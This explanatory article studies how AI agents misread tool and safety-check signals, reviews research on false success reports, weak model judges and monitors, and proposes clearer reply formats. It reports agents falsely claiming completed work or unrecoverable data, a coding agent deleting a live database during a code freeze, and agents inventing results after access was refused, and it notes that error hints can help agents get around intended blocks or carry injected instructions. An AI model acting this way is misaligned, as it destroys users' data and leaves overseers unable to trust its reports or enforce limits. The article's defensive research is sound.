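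In one run, an agent using the model Llama-3.3-70B entered a username and password and clicked the login button. A "Logout" link appeared. The agent correctly noted that this indicated a successful login, but then clicked the link, which logged it out. The page showed "Login" again. The agent's final report was "Login link is present, indicating a successful login."

The link is easy to misread because it names what a click will do, which is the opposite of the user's current state. "Logout" means the user is logged in. The agent read the link correctly at one step and incorrectly at the next, so it did not simply lack the rule. It may have repeated its earlier sentence with the new word filled in.

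The false report did no harm on a practice site, but it followed the more basic mistake of clicking the link at all. To test whether the link's position was a cause, the developer added three decoy links at the top of the page, which moved "Logout" from first place to fourth. The failure rate fell from 38 percent to zero in 26 runs. This suggests that position mattered, since the link's wording had not changed. The rate had varied between 10 and 60 percent from session to session, but even at 10 percent, 26 clean runs would happen only about 6 percent of the time.

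The order of events is clear because the program logged each click and the agent's stated reason for it, then checked the page independently. The cause is less certain. Another model, Mistral Small, saw the same link in the same position and stopped, so position alone doesn't explain the extra click. Nobody can repeat the test on the same service because the company that hosted the Llama model has withdrawn the model.

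### Deletions that had other causes

Some of the most widely reported accidents with agents did not begin with a misread signal. In September 2026 an agent repairing software for analysing stock options deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a test environment containing *junctions*, or pointers to folders elsewhere on the disk. It treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. It also damaged the project's Git repository, which stores earlier versions, so the owner could not recover the file history from it.

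The agent was wrong about what it was deleting, but the published summary does not mention any check that reported a block or any failed command that the agent mistook for a success. If no check was reporting a result, a clearer result could not have helped. Limiting which folders the agent could change, or keeping a backup on another computer, would have been more useful.

The Tom's Hardware article *Google's Agentic AI wipes user's entire hard drive without permission* describes a similar case, in which the command also had the wrong target and Antigravity erased a user's whole D: drive instead of clearing only one project's cache, a folder of temporary files.

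*Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files* describes damage caused by a programming error. The agent wrote a command that opened each file for writing before reading it. This emptied the file, so the command read nothing and wrote almost nothing back. The error affected about 54 files. The agent had reported a successful build, which was true when the build ran, before the damage. Relying on that out-of-date report to judge the current files could have delayed discovery of the loss, but did not cause it.

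*An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. A freeze is an instruction, so the deletion looks more like a disregarded order than a misread result. Afterwards, though, the agent declared recoverable data lost, as with Gupta's files. It told the owner, Jason Lemkin, that restoring the database was impossible, but ITPro quotes him as saying that the restoration worked.

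One less publicised report does describe a misread signal, though it was ordinary software that misread it. In *Critical Workspace Sync Failure*, a user on Google's AI developer forum says that a program watching a project's files took a timeout to mean that a folder was empty and began deleting files to match. The user also says the deletions were logged as the user's own. Nobody appears to have confirmed the report.

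### What incident records leave out

Counting such reports would not show how often agents misread signals, because a rate requires the number of tasks in which a misreading could have happened, and neither database gives that number. Even the count of incidents is unreliable. *Gemini CLI Bug Report*, another forum post, reports that Gemini CLI deleted a folder named "Claude-code-experiments" and presents this as an attack on a competitor's product. The name matches Gupta's folder, so this is probably his case again, with a motive added. Counting both posts would then probably record one incident as two deletions, although the files probably survived. Rates of false success come from experiments that check the result of every run.

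Errors that people notice are also more likely to be reported. Files missing from a desktop attract attention, and an agent's abject apology is newsworthy. The Antigravity user discovered the missing files only by searching for them, and someone who accepted the agent's summary would have had nothing to report. Invented refusals probably go unreported for the same reason.

Even a user who notices a fault may be unable to report it. The Antigravity user first tried the product's feedback form, which froze after they clicked "Submit" and showed neither a confirmation nor an error. The user then posted the report on a public forum.

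It is also hard to tell from a record whether a clearer signal would have prevented the harm. If the `move` command had printed the full path of the destination, Gupta could have gone straight to his C: drive, but the agent might still have announced a loss because it could not look there. In the Antigravity case, an error after "Accept all" would have warned the user, but it would have stopped the false report only if the agent had also received the error and taken it into account. To find out, someone would have to run the same task many times and change only the signal, which nobody has reported doing for either incident.

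## How a misreading spreads through agents and escapes review

The news site and the incident databases that covered Gupta's files relied on his account, which relied on what the agent had told him. Systems that pass work from one agent to another have the same weakness. The first agent summarizes the result of a check in a sentence, and whoever comes next reads only that sentence.

Suppose a company's purchasing agent screens a new supplier. The screening service replies with a status of 200 and, in another field, `"decision": "blocked"`. The agent notices only the 200 and writes "Supplier screened, no problems found." A second agent then drafts a contract, and a manager signs it. Even if both read carefully, they see the same sentence they would see if the supplier had passed.

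In the notation used earlier, *e*(*s*) is the signal for state *s*. Let *w* be the first reader's rule for turning a signal into words, so that later readers receive *w*(*e*(*s*)). The service sent different signals for a blocked supplier and a permitted one, so the purchasing agent's error was a convention mismatch. But the agent writes the same words for both signals, so its summary is an overloaded signal, and no later reader can tell from it whether the supplier was blocked.

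### Where the information is lost

Information can also disappear before the first agent writes anything. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) examined ToolUniverse, which gives agents access to scientific databases and software. A request passes from the agent to a wrapper, a small program that presents the database as a tool, then to the database's API and finally to the database. The researchers looked for calls that seemed to succeed but returned replies inadequate for the task, with no warning to the agent or the user.

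The researchers drew 63 resources at random. An AI agent compared each one's documentation, website, API and wrapper, listed discrepancies that might cause such a failure, and wrote test questions for them. A second agent answered the questions using ToolUniverse, and the first agent judged whether the suspected failure had occurred. Two of the researchers then rechecked 198 test cases covering 15 of the resources and confirmed 91 failures.

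| Where the failure arose | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| API | 52 | BiGG Models' API left out the organism for a model, although its website showed it |
| Wrapper | 25 | ClinVar's wrapper dropped the field showing which submissions count towards a genetic variant's classification |
| Database, agent or undetermined | 14 | the agent took a ChIP-Atlas score of 500 for a raw count, when the score is logarithmic |

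One of the API failures involved ClinicalTrials.gov, a register of medical studies. When a study had no results, the website displayed "No Results Posted", but the agent received an overloaded signal, consisting of a success status and an empty list.

Singh and colleagues call what can happen next *silent amplification*. A search of EMDB, a database of molecular structures, returns at most 1,000 of its more than 61,000 entries. If the agent describes these as "the records", a harmless limit on reply size becomes a false claim that the search was complete. The researchers noticed that their agent usually mentioned obvious failures, such as denied access, but often didn't mention possible truncation.

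The counts don't show where information usually gets lost, because comparing documentation is much better at finding gaps in an API or wrapper than at finding an agent's mistakes. The researchers warn that their proportions are not representative. Some of the 91 cases are just missing features, such as an analysis available on a website but not through its API. None of the cases involves a safety check, although a wrapper could omit a block in the same way.

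### How often agents report a success that did not happen

The next error can occur in the agent's own report. A *false success* is an agent's claim that a task is done when the state of the system shows it isn't. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often false successes occurred in two benchmarks that check the system's final state.

The first, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Models from eight families completed 9,876 runs, of which 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. "Your refund has been processed" counted as a false success, and "I'm unable to process this refund" as an honest failure. A person checked 100 of the failures labelled as false successes and agreed with the label in 92.

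False successes made up 45 percent of failures in the airline tasks and 48 percent in the retail tasks. Since most runs succeeded, they were roughly a tenth of all runs in each set. Their share of failures varied by model, from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose written reasoning tended to contain arguments that a request should have worked rather than checks of whether it had.

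In the telecoms tasks, only 3 percent of failures were false successes. The simulated customer could check the system's state independently, which may have exposed false claims before the conversation ended. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because the benchmark has only one such domain, which produced just 15 false successes.

The second benchmark, AppWorld, gives agents tasks in simulated apps for email, shopping and payments. Agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so nobody has to interpret their wording. They recorded "success" in 1,425 (75.8 percent) of the 1,879 failed runs that had such a record. This figure covers only two of the four agent designs, because the other two always recorded success when they finished. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, are several generations old. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a current coding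 agent would make a false claim.

People who use agents at work report the same problem. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find 6,623 complaints about agents' conduct in Reddit posts. In 679 of them (10.3 percent), the agent had reported something it had not done. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise. Like the incident records, these complaints don't give a rate per task. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who expected the kinds of failure they considered most serious to be the hardest to notice.

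### Why model judges miss false successes

Companies with thousands of runs to review often use a second model to judge whether the first one completed its task. Advani tested how well such judges could separate false successes from real ones, using AUROC. Each judge scores every run for how suspicious it is, and AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect judge would get 1.

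Advani tried five judge models with five sets of instructions, including a checklist and a direction to go through the run turn by turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.64, when it could not see the agent's closing message. The same model scored 0.63 when given the benchmark's own list of required actions. A simple text classifier, trained on labelled examples to recognise words and word pairs typical of false successes, scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen.

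Advani's explanation is that the judges took confident closing language as evidence that the work was done. On a completeness scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges scored runs with phrases such as "has been processed" 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs in which the agent admitted failure. This cue helps a judge recognise a failure that the agent admits, but it doesn't help the judge find a false success, because an agent that really issued a refund would use the same phrase.

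However, the closing message can't be the whole explanation. Removing it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64 and lowered DeepSeek-R1's from 0.57 to 0.55. Both judges still had the tool results but made little use of them. In AppWorld, the judges saw only a list of API calls. They seem to have taken a long list as a sign of completion, and none scored above 0.54.

Unlike the judges, the classifier had learned from labelled examples. Its AUROC fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse. It detects typical wording and can't check whether a particular refund exists.

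One of Advani's comparisons also exaggerates the classifier's advantage. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10 percent of runs, the classifier found 72 percent of the false successes and the best judge found 13 percent. But judging by the published figures, false successes made up about 7 percent of the classifier's test runs and about 45 percent of the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of its runs could have found only about 22 percent of the false successes. AUROC is the fairer comparison because it does not depend on the share of false successes.

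### What the reviewer can see

In *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), a script correctly handled 100 requests to a simulated support desk. Mohammadi then made 300 faulty versions of these runs, each with one error, such as issuing a refund without the required eligibility check. In 200 of them, the final reply to the customer was identical to the one in the correct run.

A model given only the request and the reply flagged between 34 and 76 percent of those 200 faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones.

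Even when the model could see the steps, it usually did not check the reply against them. In another 50 runs, Mohammadi added an invented statement to the reply, such as a claim that the agent had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The model caught the invented statement in only nine of those runs.

Advani's judges did much worse even though they also saw the tool results. This may be because most of Mohammadi's faults broke a written procedure that the reviewer had been given. When a model handled 60 requests itself, without planned faults, the step-by-step reviewer caught only 6 of the 13 runs that went wrong.

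A program can do some of the comparison instead. In the tests of broken tools described earlier, 6 to 26 percent of runs with a planned fault ended in a confident fabrication, depending on the model. Kaynar and colleagues attribute much of this to *silent ingestion*, in which an agent accepts faulty data when it first receives it and bases its answer on it. When a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agents repeated the call at most once in 91 percent of runs.

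The researchers then added a monitor that compares the agent's answer with the tools' structured output, such as database rows. Its code rejects an answer if none of the answer's main values appear in any tool's output. It also recalculates totals, averages and counts from the rows the agent retrieved. A language model then checks only whether the answer addresses the original question. After a rejection, the agent gets one chance to revise.

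With the monitor, fabrications fell from 17.3 to 10.8 percent of runs, and correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 percent. An early version only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 of correct ones. The structured output probably doesn't explain all of the final version's success, because the monitor also advised agents after errors and used a stronger model than any of the agents did.

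The monitor helped least with partial data, where the fabrication rate fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. A total calculated from half a table agrees with the half the agent received. The monitor also started only after an error appeared, and in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault it never acted. A reviewer who can see the tool's output can correct the agent's misreading of it, but not an omission from before the output reached the agent.

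### A worked example with two readers

Suppose a system makes 10,000 checks a day and 1 percent of them, or 100, return a block. An agent reads every permission correctly but mistakes 5 percent of the blocks for permissions. Five blocked actions go ahead each day unless a reviewer stops them.

A reviewer who sees only the agent's summaries gets 9,905 reports of permission each day, five of them false, and can't tell which. Sending back a random fifth of the reports would, on average, catch one false report and cause 1,980 needless investigations a day.

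Now suppose the reviewer sees the original signals and also misreads 5 percent of blocks. If the two readers' errors are independent, the reviewer misses 5 percent of the agent's five daily errors, so one blocked action gets through every four days on average.

Independence means that the reviewer is no more likely to misread a block that the agent misread than any other block. Let *A* be the event that the agent misreads a given block and *B* the event that the reviewer does. The chance that both do is always

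P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* | *A*),

where P(*B* | *A*) is the chance that the reviewer errs given that the agent has. The calculation above assumed that this equals P(*B*), or 5 percent.

The assumption usually fails because some blocks are harder to read than others. Suppose 95 of the day's blocks are clear, and each reader misreads 1 percent of them. The other five have a confusing format, and each reader misreads 81 percent of those. Each reader still makes five errors a day on average, since 95 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81 = 5. But both readers misread the same block about 3.3 times a day, since 95 × 0.01² + 5 × 0.81² ≈ 3.3.

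| Reviewer | Blocked actions that go ahead each day |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Sees only the summaries | 5 |
| Sees the signals, with independent errors | 0.25 |
| Sees the signals, but finds the same five confusing | 3.3 |
| Sees the signals, but applies the agent's wrong rule | 5 |

The last row describes two readers who share a convention mismatch. For example, if both treat a hook's exit code 2 as an ordinary fault, the second reader will not catch the first reader's error.

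Using a different model as the reviewer may help less than expected. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choices. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

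The 60 percent figure shows that different models tend to give the same wrong answers. It can't replace the 5 percent in the example, because it isn't the chance that a reviewer errs when the agent has erred. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between language models and a different type of automated judge, and only small gains from using one after the other.

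Asking the same model several times has a similar limit. Mohammadi took a majority vote of three readings, which still missed 42 of the 50 invented statements. In 32 of those 42 cases, none of the three readings had flagged the run. A company also cannot reliably estimate its error rate from how often its reviewers disagree because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, models that consistently make the same mistake do not contradict each other.

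### When agents talk to each other

When agents discuss their answers, their errors can become even less independent. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied groups of agents answering questions in medicine, finance, coding and other fields. In most tasks, each agent first answered alone, then saw the others' answers before revising its own. The researchers classified what went wrong in 3,211 runs that ended with an incorrect answer.

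The taxonomy has six categories of failure: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. A run could fall into several. Recovery failures, in which the group did not correct an error, appeared in 94.9 percent of the runs, and consensus failures, such as agreeing too early, appeared in 83.4 percent.

For comparison, the researchers examined 500 runs that ended correctly and found at least one error in 91 percent of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35 percent. But 60 percent of the failed runs kept a wrong framing of the question despite correction, compared with 8 percent of the successful ones. Part of this gap may come from the labelling, because the model that labelled the failed runs had access to the outcome, while the one that labelled the successful runs did not.

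Groups of agents that reached a premature consensus were also 2.8 times as likely as comparable groups to ignore a tool's result later, although they did so in only 11.6 percent of cases. Pitre and colleagues caution that this order of events does not prove that the consensus caused the agents to ignore the result.

A single agent with the right answer often failed to persuade the rest. Correct minorities changed the group's answer in 5.8 percent of runs and lost in 13.5 percent. When the initial majority was wrong, the group ended with the right answer only about a third of the time. In the same way, other agents repeating "no problems found" could outvote the only agent that had read a block correctly.

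Increasing a group from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but letting agents retrieve source documents did, lowering the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 percent on two sets of questions that require several facts. Some of that improvement is unsurprising because the documents contained facts the agents needed. The agents were also debating questions with known answers. They were not passing safety check results along a chain, where a later agent may never get the chance to disagree.

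## Designing signals that are hard to misread

A reviewer can't recover a verdict from a summary that omits it, so the best place to prevent a misreading is the reply that the first reader receives. Suppose a purchasing agent asks a records service for a supplier's bank details. The service doesn't let agents see them, and it replies:

```json
{
  "status": "ok",
  "data": [],
  "message": "Sorry, I can't help with that request."
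}
```

A program that checks `status` reads the response as a success, and one that checks `data` treats the supplier as having no bank details on file. Only the message shows that the request was refused, and programs can't interpret prose reliably. Even an agent that understands the message can't tell whether a rule forbids the request or the access check has crashed.

### Repairing one reply

The service should first give the verdict its own field. It can then rename the old `status` field `delivery`, which shows only that the service handled the request.

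The service also needs to document every value the verdict can take and never send any others. Four are enough here: `permitted`, `blocked`, `check_failed` and `not_checked`. None of these contains another, so a program that searches for one won't match another by mistake, as a search for "safe" could match "unsafe". A check that never runs can't report `not_checked`, so the program that assembles the reply has to start with that value and change it only when the check returns a result.

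The word `blocked` alone doesn't give an agent enough information to choose its next step. The reply can include the reason as a short code for programs and as a sentence for people and models. Another field should show whether a retry can help. If the request was for an action such as a payment, the reply should also show whether the action took effect, because a retry could repeat it.

The service should remove every default that could be read as permission. A blocked reply shouldn't have a `data` field, since an empty list could be a genuine answer. A reader should treat a verdict it doesn't recognize as missing, and if the verdict on bank details is missing, it should stop.

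```json
{
  "delivery": "handled",
  "verdict": "blocked",
  "reason_code": "restricted_field",
  "reason": "Agents may not read suppliers' bank details.",
  "retry": "no",
  "next_step": "Call request_approval to ask the finance team."
}
```

Claude Code's hooks already have some of these features. A script puts its verdict in `permissionDecision` and its explanation in `permissionDecisionReason`. When Claude Code's automatic mode denies a tool call, a hook can also set a `retry` field to let the model try again. According to Anthropic, Claude Code ignores this field if the classifier that reviews tool calls produced no verdict.

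### Programs that can't skip the refusal

Programs often rely on exit codes because the codes are easy to check. Phorge, a project that makes software development tools, argues that one exit code can cover conditions that call for very different responses. It adds that any programming environment able to handle errors properly can also read a command's output.

A *result type* makes it harder for a program to use the output without reading the verdict. In the programming language Rust, for example, a programmer can define a type whose value is always exactly one of the four states, and attach the bank details only to `Permitted`:

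```rust
match reply {
    Permitted(details) => pay(details),
    Blocked(reason) => request_approval(reason),
    CheckFailed => retry_then_report(),
    NotChecked => stop_and_report(),
}
```

Rust won't compile the program if it leaves out one of the cases. The program also can't pay by accident after a refusal, because the details it needs to pay exist only in the first case. In the earlier code-review example, a client built this way would have had no empty string to pass to the release gate.

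Programmers can still defeat the type by writing a catch-all case that proceeds, much like the empty error handlers that Yuan and colleagues found in Java programs. The type exists only inside the program and replies arrive as text, so the code that converts them must turn an unknown word into `NotChecked` or report an error. No result type can force a language model to read a field, because the model receives only text.

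### Errors that reach the model

The designer of an agent's tools also has to decide whether an error goes to the model or to the harness, the program that runs the model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, has a separate kind of error for each. Model Context Protocol's *Errors* explains that a *tool error* is technically a successful reply with a field called `isError` set to `true`. The model reads its text and can respond to it. A *protocol error* goes to the harness, and the model never sees it. For instance, if a model asks for a note called "drafts" that doesn't exist, a tool error can list the notes that do exist, and the model can ask for one of those.

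The standard used to class "invalid arguments" as protocol errors and "invalid input data" as tool errors, although a single mistake could fit both descriptions. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025) gives the example of a flight-booking tool that rejects dates in the past. When the rejection was a protocol error, the model didn't receive the reason, and the code editor Cursor typically sent the same request three times. The revised standard classes all such rejections as tool errors, so the model can read that the date must be in the future. The revision didn't change the format of replies, so existing programs kept working.

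The `isError` field marks a failure but doesn't distinguish a block from a crash. Mehan (2026) tested how much else a program can learn from an MCP reply in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* Mehan deliberately caused 21 failures on ten servers, for example by calling tools that didn't exist or sending the wrong type of value. The table shows how many replies gave each piece of information to a program that read only the fields, and to a reader that also understood the text.

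| Information in the reply | Fields only | Fields and text |
|---|---|---|
| The call failed | 18 | 21 |
| The general remedy, such as correcting the request | 8 | 19 |
| The cause | 0 | 19 |
| What needs correcting | 0 | 18 |
| A complete corrected request | 0 | 0 |
| Whether and when it is safe to repeat the call | 0 | 0 |

Three of the failures looked like successes except for their text. The zeros in the last row partly reflect the choice of failures. To avoid harming the servers, Mehan caused no timeouts, rate limits or half-finished actions, which are the cases where it matters most whether a retry is safe. Only one of the 21 failures concerned access. Mehan coded all the replies alone, so nobody has independently checked the coding.

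Mehan suggests separating the fields that the harness acts on from the explanation that people and models read. The harness would check the fields first and stop if it didn't recognise a code. It would also compare the server's claims with what it already knew, because a server can be wrong about whether a retry is safe.

A code alone may not help a model much. When Mehan added a code that named the cause, the small model Llama 3.2 chose the preferred remedy in 39 of 105 attempts, compared with 42 without the code. An even smaller Qwen model chose it in 5, compared with 6 without the code. Stating the remedy in a sentence raised the scores to 105 and 30, but that mostly tests whether a model follows an instruction.

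### Next steps that the reader can take

A suggested next step is useful only if the reader can carry it out. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) examined 3,001 error messages in 150 popular MCP servers. Of those messages, 949 suggested a next step, and half of those steps depended on something the server couldn't know, such as whether the caller had a terminal.

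Xu and Wu then made tool calls fail in 168 test scenarios and varied only the error message. The five OpenAI models they tested could call tools but couldn't open a terminal or a web page. When a login had expired and the message gave only the cause, the agents recovered in 82 percent of runs. Adding a suggestion from a real server, "Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth", reduced the recovery rate to 45 percent, although the agents had a login tool that would have solved the problem. The rate for GPT-6 Astra, the largest GPT-6 model, fell from 75 to 6 percent. Replacing the command with the name of the login tool brought the average to 84 percent.

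The wording of rate-limit messages made an even larger difference. Agents recovered in 6 percent of runs when the message was "Wait before retrying" and in 88 percent when it named the call to repeat. However, the simulated service accepted repeated calls immediately, so the test didn't penalise agents for retrying too soon.

The results for missing permissions are the most relevant to safety blocks. When the message gave only the cause, the agents nearly always stopped and never completed the task. Naming the login tool raised completion to 53 percent. Xu and Wu count this as recovery, which is correct in their scenarios because logging in was the right repair. If somebody had withheld the permission on purpose, though, stopping would have been correct, and the hint would have helped agents get around the block. A blocked reply should therefore suggest only a step the system's owner wants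 the agent to take, such as `request_approval` in the repaired reply.

### Warnings attached to plausible results

A tool can't signal a failure that it hasn't detected. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) addresses this with a program that looks for results in the usual format that can't be right, such as a negative price. The monitor learns rules from runs in which the tools worked properly, for example that a price is always positive or that a reply always repeats the ID in the request. If a result breaks a rule, the monitor leaves it in place and attaches a *receipt*, a note that the agent is free to ignore. The receipt names the broken rule and lists tools the agent could use to recover.

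The researchers tested receipts on ToolMaze, a benchmark in which tools fail during multi-step tasks. When tools failed silently, four models completed 35 of 320 runs without receipts and 90 with them, a rise from 10.9 to 28.1 percent. In paired comparisons, 62 runs succeeded only with receipts and seven only without them.

The list of tools seems to have produced most of this benefit. In a separate test on two of the models, removing the list brought completion back to its original level, and restoring it added 11.4 percentage points. A precise description of the broken rule worked no better than a general caution, though the test could have missed an effect smaller than about 18 points. These results, like Xu and Wu's, suggest that a usable next step helps agents more than a fuller diagnosis.

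Receipts also improved completion in a simulated shop, by 14 points with one model and 12 with another. With the first model, all of the net gain came from orders with an invalid status. Receipts about incorrect totals made no overall difference, perhaps because the agents completed 70 percent of those tasks without help.

The monitor issued 16 false receipts in 114 runs where nothing was wrong. Five tasks succeeded only with the monitor and five only without it. It also missed many faults that its rules didn't cover. It detected about 46 percent of faults based on real incidents. In one breakdown of those results, it caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values but only 6 of 27 in plausible text. It would probably have as much trouble detecting a refusal written as an ordinary sentence in a data field.

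### Where the message appears

The same message can affect an agent differently depending on where it appears in the model's context. Woo and colleagues studied this in 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They divided tool errors into four kinds and wrote a sentence of guidance for three of them.

| Kind of error | Example | Correct next action | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | the service is briefly unavailable | repeat the call | retrying should work |
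| Fixable | a required value is empty | correct the value and call again | the error states what to change |
| Unrecoverable | the service denies permission | stop and tell the user | neither a retry nor a new value will help |
| Ambiguous | a file is missing | depends on the task | none |

They then compared five ways of presenting a failure. In the last three, a note repeated the failed call and its error before giving the guidance.

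| Version | Failed call and result | Position of the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | kept | no guidance |
| Added to result | kept | at the end of the tool's result |
| Failure replaced | removed | usually at the end of the user's earlier message |
| Failure kept, new message | kept | in a user message after the failure |
| Failure removed, new message | removed | in a new user message |

Moving the error out of the tool's result and adding guidance each improved the next action in five of the first six models. But replacing the failure caused Llama-3.1-8B to keep calling tools after an unrecoverable error. Even with "Do not call any tool again." added, the model still stopped in none of 60 cases, whereas it stopped in 59 when a new user message followed the failed call.

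Across all 13 models, keeping the failure message and adding a new one after it led to more correct actions than replacing it, by 3.9 percentage points among the smaller models and 5.3 among the larger ones. Two Llama models accounted for the whole advantage. After an unrecoverable error, Llama-3.3-70B stopped 95 percent of the time with the original message alone, 2 percent when a note replaced that message, and 100 percent when the message stayed and a new one followed.

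Woo and colleagues built this last version into an inference engine, the program that runs a model, so that the engine itself detected and classified errors. On explicit errors in ToolMaze, the success rate rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. For permanent faults, success meant only that the model had stopped.

The engine's guidance produced no measurable gain on Loud/Quiet, a set of 24 longer tasks. Scores changed by −1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones. These figures cover only explicit errors, so they aren't explained by the silent corruption in Loud/Quiet, which the engine couldn't have detected. A likelier reason is that Loud/Quiet scores the final state after many steps, while the guidance affects only one step. The engine also gave no guidance when a tool was missing, because it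 classed that error as ambiguous.

The engine had to infer the kind of error from its wording. On ToolMaze, it gave correct guidance for 29.8 percent of explicit errors, wrong guidance for 3.9 percent and none for the rest. A client that had the exact kind of each fault scored 16.8 points higher with the smaller models and 18.5 points higher with the larger ones. These results support having the tool report whether a retry can help, since it usually has better information than a program that receives only the error message.

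The result most relevant to safety blocks comes from the small coding test described earlier, in which a service refused access. With the engine's guidance, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent using Qwen3-8B reported the problem in 67 percent of runs and wrote a file of invented results in 33 percent. With Qwen3-32B, each happened in 50 percent of runs.

Because retries can duplicate actions, Woo and colleagues recommend giving the guidance for transient errors only after calls that are safe to repeat.

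### Reporting what actually happened

Many commands print nothing when they succeed, and an agent may not know how to interpret the empty output. In one of Carlini's tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro received an empty output while resolving a conflict between two versions of a file and asked for more context instead of continuing. The harness in *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by inserting the message "Your command ran successfully and did not produce any output".

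As Yang and colleagues describe it, the SWE-agent harness adds a message saying that a command ran successfully whenever its output is empty. SWE-agent solved 18 percent of 300 programming problems, compared with 11 percent for the same model using an ordinary command line, but they didn't test the message separately, so its contribution is unknown. The message can also be wrong, because a command can fail without printing anything. For example, `test -f report.txt` prints nothing whether or not the file exists, and only its exit code shows which is the case. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes a later harness that includes the exit code with every command's output.

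Even an exit code shows only what the command reported. To learn whether an action took effect, a harness has to check the result itself, just as the operators at Three Mile Island needed to check the valve itself. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* describes a harness that checks the result after an unclear reply. The check returns true, false or unknown. The harness repeats the action only if the answer is false, and waits and checks again if it is unknown. The check has to cover the whole result, because an invoice can appear in a table without its amount.

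The researchers tested the method in a simulation with frequent faults, where an agent had to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. The method raised the success rate from 64 to 100 percent and cut the share of runs with duplicate actions from 72 to 20 percent. In a separate comparison, checking without ever retrying did slightly better (80 percent success) than checking and then retrying (72 percent), which suggests that most of the benefit came from the check. The researchers wrote checks by hand for only two tasks, and writing them for a system with hundreds of tools would take much more work.

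### Breaking the check on purpose

Designers can find out how a reader interprets a signal by producing every state deliberately, a method called *fault injection*. The records service would need at least these tests:

| What the tester does | What the reader receives | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
| Requests an allowed record | `permitted`, with data | use the data |
| Requests bank details | `blocked` | ask for approval |
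| Crashes the access check | `check_failed` | retry, then report |
| Disconnects the access check | `not_checked` | stop and report |
| Misspells the verdict | a value not on the list | stop and report |
| Deletes the verdict | data without a verdict | stop and report |
| Cuts the connection | nothing | retry, then report |

The test with an allowed record detects a reader that always stops. Mehan found that a program that always stops did no harm in any of the 21 cases, but it also never chose the preferred remedy.

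To learn whether the signal caused an error, a tester has to change the signal and keep everything else the same. Xu and Wu did this by starting each run of a scenario from the same saved state. Tests should also start each tool the way the agent's harness does. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) recommends this because the harness often supplies the file paths and settings that cause a failure, so a tool that works when a programmer starts it directly may still fail for an agent.

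Fault injection can also target the connection to the model. Woo and colleagues cite AgentChaos, which corrupts a model's API replies and lowered success rates by up to 50 points. These tests can't reveal faults the tester hasn't thought of. Panthi and Abdelfattah's monitor missed more than half of the faults based on real incidents for the same reason.

### Objections to more detailed signals

Four verdicts may be easier to confuse than two, but merging them would produce an overloaded signal, and a program that only has to decide whether to proceed can still test for `permitted` alone. Confusion is a stronger concern with long lists of reason codes, which didn't help Mehan's small models. A designer should add a verdict only if it calls for a different action, and put finer distinctions in a separate field.

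Detailed reasons can also help someone who is trying to get past the check. If a filter's reply includes the phrase that triggered the block, the person can reword the request. A reply can be clear with only a notice that a rule blocked the request and instructions for appealing, while the details go in a log for staff. Claude's refusals are a compromise, since they usually name only a broad policy area. Withholding details also means that honest users can't tell what to change after a mistaken block. Whatever the wording, someone who can distinguish `blocked` from `permitted` can keep experimenting. Limiting the number of attempts is a better defence than disguising blocks as outages, which would mislead honest readers too.

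Agents tend to follow suggested next steps, which gives attackers another opening. Woo and colleagues point out that their method copies a tool's error text into a user message, where a model may give it more authority. An attacker who controls the error text could add instructions to it. A harness can reduce this risk by accepting next steps only from a fixed list.

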